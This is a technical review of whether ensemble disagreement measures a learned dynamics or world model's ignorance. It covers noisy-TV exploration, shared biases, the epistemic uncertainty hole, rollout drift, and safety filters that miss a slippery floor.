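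Pathak and colleagues tested this in a one-step environment built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The agent sees an image of a 0 or a 1. A 0 is always followed by another 0, while a 1 is followed by a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. As the agent saw more transitions, the reward based on prediction error levelled off but stayed higher for 1s than for 0s. The reward based on disagreement fell almost to zero for both, as it should once the agent has nothing left to learn.

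This experiment measures shrinkage directly by plotting the estimate against the amount of data. It is an easy case, though, because the agent made no choices, the test images came from the same source as the training images, and the features came from a network that could already classify digits. The result confirms that random outcomes don't keep an ensemble disagreeing forever, but it doesn't show whether the same ensemble would still disagree about transitions it had never seen.

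### What the agents did with the reward

In their other experiments, Pathak and colleagues measured behavior, such as scores and contact with objects, and did not plot the disagreement. These results show whether the reward led agents somewhere useful. They are only indirect evidence about whether disagreement shrinks, because an agent can leave a noisy place once disagreement is higher elsewhere, even if it is still far from zero in the noisy place.

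One test used a version of the 3D maze from Burda and colleagues, with a small reward for reaching a fixed goal. The disagreement agent and the prediction-error agent learned about equally well without the television, but the disagreement agent did better with it.

In Atari games, the agents learned from intrinsic reward only, and the game score measured how well they explored. In most of the usual, nearly deterministic games, disagreement matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods. Pathak and colleagues then made the actions "sticky", so that at each step the game might repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, disagreement beat the other methods, although in Pong it started slightly behind the prediction-error agent before overtaking it.

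Two variants show that the choice of estimate matters. One replaced the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout and did worse in the sticky games. Pathak and colleagues suspect that dropout doesn't capture uncertainty well in practice. The other rewarded the variance of the networks' errors instead of the variance of their predictions. It did much worse, because the errors can have zero variance even when the networks disagree. For example, if the box slides 5 cm and two networks predict 4 and 6 cm, their squared errors are equal.

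The last experiments involved a robot arm that could grasp or push at any of 224 × 224 points on a table and at 16 angles, about 1.6 million possible actions. Each trial was a single action, so the agent did not have to look far ahead. Trial and error is slow with so many options, so Pathak and colleagues calculated directly how to change the policy to increase disagreement, which is possible because disagreement doesn't depend on the actual outcome. In simulation, the robot learned to touch a single object about ten times faster this way than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

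"Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement" also trained a physical arm on 20 objects, with three on the table at a time, and tested it on ten new ones after 700 interactions. The arm trained with disagreement made contact in 67% of 80 attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The 1% rate is so far below random that the policy must have collapsed onto useless actions. But the prediction-error policy also used the slower trial-and-error training, so the gap between 67% and 1% reflects both the reward and the training method. The robot experiment is very weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty shrinks.

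### Estimates measured while an agent learns

Caron and colleagues recorded expected information gain, prediction error and the entropy of the prediction as possible rewards in the Mountain Car task, using an ensemble that they updated every 64 steps. In one version of the task the noise was equally strong everywhere, and in the other it was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Expected information gain fell towards zero in much the same way in both versions. Prediction error and entropy levelled off well above zero, and entropy stayed higher in the version with uneven noise.

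The car moved at random during this test, which limits what the curves show. Moving at random, it visits less than 40% of the states in 1,000 steps and needs about 10,000 to reach 90%. Much of the decline probably took place in states the car kept revisiting.

Caron and colleagues had the agent plan its own exploration and counted how often it solved the task within 1,000 steps. With information gain, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs under uneven noise and 17 of 20 under even noise, compared with 8 and 10 with entropy. The gap under even noise is surprising, because entropy and information gain should rank the options the same way there. Caron and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned model, which can distort the entropy even where the true noise is constant. In a separate test on a chain of 50 states, Gaussian processes, which compute uncertainty with exact formulas, explored only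 marginally better than an ensemble.

Such measurements are harder to interpret when the agent chooses its own data. If average disagreement along its path stays high, the model may have failed to learn, or the agent may have moved on to new places, as it should. A fairer test measures disagreement on a fixed set of transitions while the agent explores. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) did this for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert and may also practice. It used transitions from the main policy as the fixed set and compared three ways of collecting more data.

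In *Beyond Conservatism*, the paper's own method, RECON, which seeks uncertainty on the condition that the agent can recover, reduced the disagreement most. Collecting data by uncertainty alone reduced it less than collecting data by reward alone. *Beyond Conservatism* attributes this to the uncertainty-seeking agent spending its time on novel dynamics that had little to do with the policy. That agent may well have reduced uncertainty faster elsewhere. Whether uncertainty is shrinking therefore depends on which transitions one checks, and the ones that matter for a task may be few.

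The design of the networks also affects how soon the uncertainty estimate becomes useful. In the playground with a ball and four objects, Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether the agent could push every object to a single spot. After 100 training iterations, the agent with graph networks got 70% of the objects there and the one with plain networks got 8%. Early on, the plain networks' disagreement was high at the walls instead of around the objects. More data closed the gap on this task, with both agents at about 90% after 250 iterations.

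### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Suppose five networks predict that a box will slide about 3 cm, and it really slides 5 cm. Their disagreement may be 0.01, but their squared error is about 4. In general, for a true outcome y,

average of (μ_b − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + disagreement,

where μ_b is the prediction of member b and μ̄ the average prediction. Disagreement is only one part of the members' average error, and the other part is the error they share. More data can shrink the first part to zero and leave the second untouched.

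Shared errors are common enough in practice to cause trouble. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) compared ensemble disagreement with true error in networks that predict the forces between atoms, where researchers use disagreement to choose which configurations to add to the training data. The ensembles were prone to shared bias and overconfidence, to a degree that varied with the network's architecture and the physical system. The paper concludes that such uncertainty estimates need careful calibration. Ensembles of dynamics models are similar, since they also learn a physical function and their disagreement is used to choose training data.

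Networks that are too simple can fail in the opposite way. Sancaktar and colleagues write that disagreement should shrink with more data "given enough capacity of the predictors", but they do not test this condition. Suppose the true function has two bumps of height 1 and each network can represent only one. If half the members fit the left bump and half fit the right, then at either bump half of them predict 1 and half predict 0. The variance there is 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 however much data arrives. An agent rewarded for disagreement would keep returning to the bumps, just as an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps returning to static. If there were a single best compromise instead, all the members would find it, and the ensemble would agree on a wrong function.

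A partial remedy is to compare disagreement with error on transitions the model has not trained on. *Beyond Conservatism* did so for RECON. Near the expert's recordings, larger disagreement generally went with larger error. Further away, the relation was weaker and error no longer rose steadily with disagreement, partly because errors there also build up over long rollouts. The paper concludes that disagreement is good enough to rank transitions for data collection but does not give a calibrated estimate of the error at any one point.

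### When more data raise the uncertainty

Even a perfect Bayesian learner's uncertainty can rise after an observation. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to a slot machine paying one time in ten and probability 0.1 to it paying nine times in ten. The epistemic variance of the payout probability is 0.058. If the first play pays, the two hypotheses become equally likely and the variance rises to 0.16. If it doesn't, the variance falls to 0.008. Since a win has a probability of only 0.18, the expected variance after one play is 0.035, lower than the original 0.058. Uncertainty about a quantity that the agent observes directly is guaranteed to decline only on average.

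Young shows that the promise fails when the agent observes something else. Let J be an unknown fact about the world, Y the outcome the agent wants to predict, and Z a new observation. The amount by which Z reduces the epistemic uncertainty about Y is, on average,

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y),

where I(J; Z) is the information Z gives about J, and I(J; Z | Y) is the information it would give about J if the agent already knew Y. The difference can be negative. Suppose J is a hidden switch and Y a coin flip, independent of each other and both fair, and a sensor Z shows only whether they match. Before the agent reads the sensor, knowing the switch would tell it nothing about the coin, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards, knowing the switch would reveal the coin, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. The coin is exactly as hard to predict as before,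 but the agent now has a way to find out.

Young used a less artificial example with two Gaussian processes that differ only outside the region containing the data. Epistemic uncertainty at a point just outside that region rose from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. The increase is small and appears only if the agent never collects data outside the region.

These are properties of the true epistemic uncertainty, but neural-network estimates can also show the wrong trend by themselves. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on growing subsets of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, rose with the number of training images up to about 1,000, then fell as expected. With large training sets, the ensemble was more uncertain about pictures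 it got wrong than about those it got right, but with small training sets it was about equally uncertain about both.

They then varied both the size of the network and the amount of data, using networks with two hidden layers and either an ensemble or dropout. On handwritten digits, uncertainty fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew, even though a network with more parameters should have more ways to fit the same data. On photographs, the "hole" appeared as low uncertainty in the largest networks trained on the fewest images, where theory predicts the highest uncertainty. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since larger networks were somewhat more accurate.

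The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the photograph classifiers on pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Large networks trained on little data and small networks trained on a lot of data were both less uncertain about the house numbers than about ordinary test photographs, so using their uncertainty to tell the two sets apart worked worse than guessing. Fellaji and Pennerath did not explain either effect.

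An exploring agent starts with very little data and often a large network, which puts it close to the hole. It is uncertain whether dynamics models have the same problem, because they differ from the image classifiers in two ways. They usually predict continuous quantities, so their disagreement is measured as the variance between predicted means instead of the mutual information between classes. The states of a simulated robot are also much simpler than photographs, and perhaps closer to the digits, where more data did reduce uncertainty. Agents usually act at random for a while before trusting their ensembles. In the image-classification tests, this would have helped only if the random period had lasted beyond the point where uncertainty stops rising with more data.

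### Shrinking without learning

Disagreement can also fall because of training or model size. Training alone caused the fall that Young observed, from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true epistemic uncertainty about the second room stayed at 0.368. All eight ensemble members had learned to give the same hedged prediction, the best available without knowing the switch. That prediction passes calibration checks because its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

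Researchers often support a new estimator by showing that its epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows. Young objects that the uncertainty of a collapsing estimator falls too. The objection applies less to the handwritten-digit test of Pathak and colleagues, because by the end there was nothing left to learn about either kind of transition, so the correct epistemic uncertainty was zero. A complete test would also check that disagreement stays high on transitions withheld from training.

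When networks fit their data exactly, an ensemble's variance can follow the right trend but have the wrong size. In the linear case that Young analyses, the correct Bayesian variance is τ²‖P_N x‖², where τ is the scale of the prior and P_N x is the part of the input x that lies in directions the data leave undetermined. Each new independent data point removes one of those directions. With 60 dimensions, 20 independent points leave about two thirds of the variance on average, and 60 leave none. The ensemble's variance has α, the scale of the starting weights, in place of τ, so it shrinks in the same proportion but is (α/τ)² times the correct value. If α is three times τ, the ensemble overstates the variance ninefold until both variances reach zero.

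Measured epistemic uncertainty can also shrink as the model grows, even without new data. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, notes that if one trains networks in groups of M and averages the predictions within each group, the variance between the group averages is 1/M of the variance between single networks. In a demonstration with ten groups and four data points from a sine curve, the disagreement between groups shrank steadily as Kirsch increased the group size from one network to 64, although the data never changed. The uncertainty was now within the groups, which comparing their averages does not measure.

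Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like such a group, because its layers average over many units. On handwritten digits, wider networks had less epistemic uncertainty at about the same accuracy, in agreement with Fellaji and Pennerath. Kirsch also split large networks into smaller parts and recovered some of the missing uncertainty from the differences between the parts. This fits the idea, but other explanations are possible. If an agent's designers enlarge its dynamics model as its data grow, the disagreement would fall both because the model has learned more and because it is larger.

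How much this collapse harms exploration depends on how the agent uses the uncertainty estimate. In the digit experiments, wider networks showed a smaller gap in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar images, yet they were slightly better at telling the two apart. An agent that only ranks places by disagreement might therefore be unaffected by the collapse, but one that adds disagreement to a task reward with a fixed weight would explore less and less as its model grew.

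## Does ensemble disagreement still measure ignorance in image-based world models?

Ensemble disagreement still gives a fair idea of how wrong an image-based world model's next prediction will be, as long as the situation resembles the training data. It is much less reliable over long rollouts and on unfamiliar data, and it can miss a change in the environment's physics. In the clearest case, when a floor became slippery, the model's errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell. These failures matter less for exploration, where a wrong estimate mostly wastes time, than for a safety monitor that has to warn a robot when its model no longer applies.

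### Two assumptions

Plan2Explore and similar agents borrowed ensemble disagreement from models of physical states, but their ensemble members disagree about learned features of images. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that this use of disagreement assumes that the members' predictions spread out where training data are scarce. It also assumes, though researchers rarely say so, that whatever is new in the world also looks new in the model's inputs.

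Suppose a robot has spent weeks pushing boxes across a dry floor. Painting a box bright green changes the images, so the ensemble members may disagree about them. But if someone waxes the floor without changing how it looks, the next image and push still resemble thousands in the training data, so every member predicts the usual slide and disagreement stays low, even though the outcome will be new. The model can detect the wax only from how far the box slides, and only if it uses the motion between recent images.

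### Rollouts that drift back to familiar places

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the error that builds up over a long rollout. They studied the recurrent state-space model used by Dreamer and Plan2Explore, a latent model that carries a memory from step to step. While the agent acts, each new image corrects the model's features, but an imagined rollout has no new images.

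Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, and running, hopping and walking robots), with five random seeds per task. They trained five additional networks to predict the next features and used the difference between the predicted distributions, or disagreement, as the uncertainty estimate. To measure the real error, they trained a decoder to turn features back into body positions, then replayed the imagined actions in the simulator. For each trained agent, they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state.

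From familiar starting points, the error in predicted body position grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the same low level, while the error kept growing. When the model received new images at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starting points and improved from unfamiliar ones.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a tendency of the imagined features to drift towards regions with plenty of training data. As a simplified example, suppose one feature is close to 0 throughout the training data, and disagreement is proportional to its distance from 0. A robot gets into an unusual position where the feature stays at 10, but the model moves the imagined feature halfway back to 0 at every step.

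| Step | True value | Predicted value | Error | Disagreement, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 3% |

The ensemble members correctly agree about the place where the rollout ends up, because they were trained on plenty of data about it, but the robot isn't there.

A probabilistic ensemble that predicted physical states failed differently on the half-cheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, but its disagreement stayed high, so a planner could have noticed the problem. The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of the best run on each task, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation, not a definitive finding. The gap between disagreement and error is better supported because it appeared across all the runs and in two versions of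 the recurrent model.

The drift also affects predicted rewards. Over 1,000 random starts per trained agent, rollouts without new images systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. A likely reason is that the familiar regions are mostly those the trained policy visits, where rewards are high. If a walking robot stumbles, its imagined rollout could drift back to normal walking, and a policy trained on such rollouts would learn that stumbling barely reduces reward.

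A rule that ends a rollout once disagreement passes a threshold would still catch many rollouts that start from unfamiliar states, because disagreement is high at first, but it would miss the error that builds up in rollouts from familiar states.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Vakalis (*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, 2026) studied a different kind of model, in which five predictors share a frozen image encoder, a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. On the cheetah task, the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and the error in their predicted features was 0.678 for states and actions from a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, for random ones. When Vakalis varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, the correlation weakened as either became more unusual.

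The 0.027 figure measures how well disagreement ranks errors within the random data, not whether disagreement is higher on random data than on familiar data. An exploring agent might therefore still use disagreement to find unfamiliar states, but it could not use it to tell which of those states its model predicts worst.

One possible fix is to combine disagreement with a score for how far a situation lies from the training data. Vakalis found that an equal mix of the two ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for the five predictors, but worse for TD-MPC2, which learns its features partly from task rewards, and LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards. The table gives the rank correlation with prediction error.

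| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

These tests included both ordinary and unusual situations, so disagreement can still be useful away from the training data. Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default for ranking errors, but trusts it only near the training data. All these results come from one task.

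Vakalis also found that the overall error in features can hide errors in physical quantities. In three LeWorldModel networks, the predicted change in features after an action pointed in nearly the right direction (a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). But the part of that change that encoded the cheetah's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate. An ensemble could therefore rank feature errors well and still give little warning of errors in speed.

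### A slippery floor and a change of light

Khan and Šiljak compared disagreement with physical error directly. They used a world model called DINO-WM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Like the model with the five predictors, DINO-WM has a frozen image encoder. A trained network predicts the next features from the last three frames. This network also receives the pusher's position and velocity as numbers, but it gets information about the block only from the images. They trained three such networks on bootstrapped data, and a small additional network, the probe, read the block's position from the predicted features.

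They ran 200 rollouts, changed something partway through each, and compared each with the same rollout without the change. The networks predicted one step ahead from real images. In a purely imagined rollout, a change in the world never reaches the model's inputs, so disagreement cannot react to it. The table shows the factor by which the change multiplied each quantity. "Surprise" is the difference between the predicted features and those of the image that arrived.

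| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove to the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

The lighting change raised disagreement more than any physical change did. The simulated motion was identical under the new light, so the 1.04 reflects only the probe's poor performance on relit images. The shove could not affect disagreement until it appeared in the model's inputs. Two steps later, when it did, disagreement was 0.74 times its usual value.

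Ensemble disagreement did worse than chance at detecting a slippery floor. With a threshold that raised a false alarm in 5% of unchanged rollouts, it flagged only 2% of slippery-floor rollouts. Surprise flagged 85% of the 80-pixel shoves at the moment they happened.

Disagreement is correlated with how far the block moves (0.57), but movement alone would be expected to raise disagreement on the slippery floor, where the block moved almost twice as far per step. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar amounts of movement, disagreement fell in all five groups, to between 0.55 and 0.86 of its usual value. Correcting for the probe's errors raised the increase in physical error from 2.79 to 3.04. A separate test at several constant levels of friction failed these checks, and Khan and Šiljak do not count it as evidence.

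In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a similar failure with a different model. They trained a Dreamer world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside it. A safety filter that relied on this uncertainty did not intervene soon enough, and the car hit an obstacle.

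### Why the predictors agree

Either the image features contain no sign of the slippery floor, or they do and the predictors ignore it. Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell changed rollouts from unchanged ones, using the same three frames of features that the predictors receive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 for the slippery floor and 1.00 for the lighting. So the features contained some sign of the slippery floor, although the classifier may have picked up on other differences between the rollouts. For the increase in friction, it scored only 0.60 from the features, compared with 0.88 from the raw pixels, so the encoder had lost much of the evidence.

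They then changed the frames that the predictors received. Replacing the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removes all motion, changed the prediction error on the slippery floor by less than 3%, although the block was sliding and the predictors needed to know its motion. Replacing the older frames with frames from a different rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors therefore use what the older frames show but not how the block moved between them. The released version of DINO-WM, which had far more training, behaved the same way.

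Using the motion could do little to improve the predictors' fit to the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the latest image and the action almost determine the next image. Friction was also the same throughout, so a network could fit the data perfectly without estimating it.

Other image-based models share part of this weakness. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of model on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a simple arm. Models trained on images estimated velocities poorly, and good task performance could hide this. When they planned with only TD-MPC2's dynamics model, without its learned rewards, values and policy, the image-trained versions did much worse on the pendulum and the cart.

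A model that ignores how objects move treats differences in floor slipperiness as noise. Suppose a box slides 2 cm on a dry floor and 6 cm on a waxed one. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, every ensemble member predicts an average of 4 cm, and a probabilistic network also predicts a variance of 4 cm², which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If the data contain only dry floors, every member predicts 2 cm and is wrong by 4 cm on the waxed one. Ensemble disagreement is close to zero in both cases.

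Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs (covariate shift) from a change in the rule that links inputs to outcomes (concept shift). New lighting changes the inputs, while a slippery floor mostly changes the rule. Khan and Šiljak argue that ensemble disagreement can detect only unusual inputs.

### What still works, and how far the results reach

Disagreement tracked error in familiar conditions. One step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions fairly well (0.80 on the same scale from guessing to perfect). The block's movement explained part of this relationship, but the correlation was still 0.41 with movement held constant.

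Over an imagined rollout, the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by step 15. After ten steps, unusual actions had multiplied the physical error by 2.6 but disagreement by only 1.2. Pooling all the steps of a rollout can hide this decline, because error and disagreement both grow with time. In Khan and Šiljak's data, step number alone ranked errors just as well as disagreement did.

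However, Vakalis did not find the full pattern defined in advance as evidence of an attractor. The five predictors' imagined features did move towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but disagreement rose roughly in a straight line over 50 steps instead of falling back. The drift may thus be strongest in recurrent models.

The main weakness of the Push-T study is its ensemble, which had only three members. Each was trained for about 5% of the released model's optimization steps, and their errors on test data were more than twice as large as that model's. Every pair of members led to the same conclusions, and because the results are ratios, a uniform change in the level of disagreement would cancel out. However, the alarm rates would probably change with better training. The tests of motion worked the same way on the released model, but it is a single network, so all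 the measurements of disagreement come from the weaker ensemble. Khan and Šiljak also used only one task and one world model, and their simulator was deterministic, so the study does not show how disagreement behaves when outcomes are random.

### Exploring and monitoring

An agent exploring an unchanging world needs to know where its data are scarce. Ensemble disagreement is best at detecting unusual inputs, and data are often scarce for those inputs. Each visit also brings data that can correct a wrong estimate.

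*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in agents built on Dreamer. Curiosity rewards, which include disagreement and prediction error, did best overall. Disagreement was among the best on 25 control tasks where the agent received body measurements, but simple prediction error did better in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools that the agent played from images.

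Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested warning signals that need only one world model. One is the spread of repeated random predictions for the same action. Another decodes the predicted features into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how much the features have changed. Busy scenes inflated all the signals, much as block movement raised disagreement in Push-T, so Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the scene's usual amount of motion. The corrected signals had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality.

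They also used the re-encoding signal as a curiosity reward to collect 50 trajectories in each of ten new tasks. After further training on these data, the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.228 with data from random actions and 0.362 with data from experts. The new tasks looked different from the old ones, which is the kind of novelty that such signals detect well.

These problems affect long-range exploration more. If an imagined rollout drifts back to familiar places, the planner will underestimate how much it could learn on a distant route, although replanning from real images reduces this error. An agent that relies on disagreement would also have no reason to test a floor again after someone waxed it, and a new lamp might send it back to places it already predicts well.

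Disagreement can help a safety monitor when the danger lies in unfamiliar states or actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a filter that treats high ensemble uncertainty as a failure to avoid. It measures uncertainty with the Jensen-Rényi divergence, as MAX does. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of trials with no filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the ensemble members' means instead cut failures to 18% but left 28% of trials unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur and warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

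Cao and Bansal tested the UNISafe filter on a real arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The filter detected sudden jerks of the dustpan because the model's inputs include the actions. When the camera images arrived late, ensemble disagreement stayed low and the filter often failed to step in. On a simulated arm, the filter raised alarms too often, which made the arm stall.

### Proposed remedies

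Cao and Bansal solve this by measuring the model's error as it happens. At each step, their filter compares the predicted features with those of the image that arrives. The recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter rates the next action by the least safe point in that region. If that point is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over. When an error falls outside the region, the filter tends to enlarge the region, so in the long run about 20% of errors fall outside.

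This filter steered the simulated car away from the obstacle in the slippery zone. In the test with late images, it rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other methods. But it can react only after the model has made an error, so a planner can't use it to compare imagined plans. It also takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, and doesn't formally guarantee safety. The measured error wouldn't suit exploration either, because it is a prediction error and could trap the agent at a noisy TV.

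Khan and Šiljak want the predictors themselves to use the motion of objects. They point to a method for legged robots that estimates friction, load and terrain from about half a second of recent states and actions, but they have not tried this in an image-based world model. Training on several levels of friction would probably fix the slippery floor, but the next change might be in something else that was constant during training.

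Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help, because members that all ignore the block's motion would not disagree about its effect. This argument is convincing for networks that differ only in their starting weights and training samples. But if some members used the motion and others did not, their predictions might well differ on a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak plan to test ensembles whose members have different encoders.

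Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift in recurrent models comes from how these models learn their features, and that a better uncertainty estimate could not remove it. They suggest restructuring the features or changing how the model infers them from images, but have not tested either.

Before relying on disagreement, a simpler precaution is to check whether the model's predictions depend on the evidence that would reveal the change. For a slippery floor, the test is to remove the motion from the input frames and see whether the predictions get worse.
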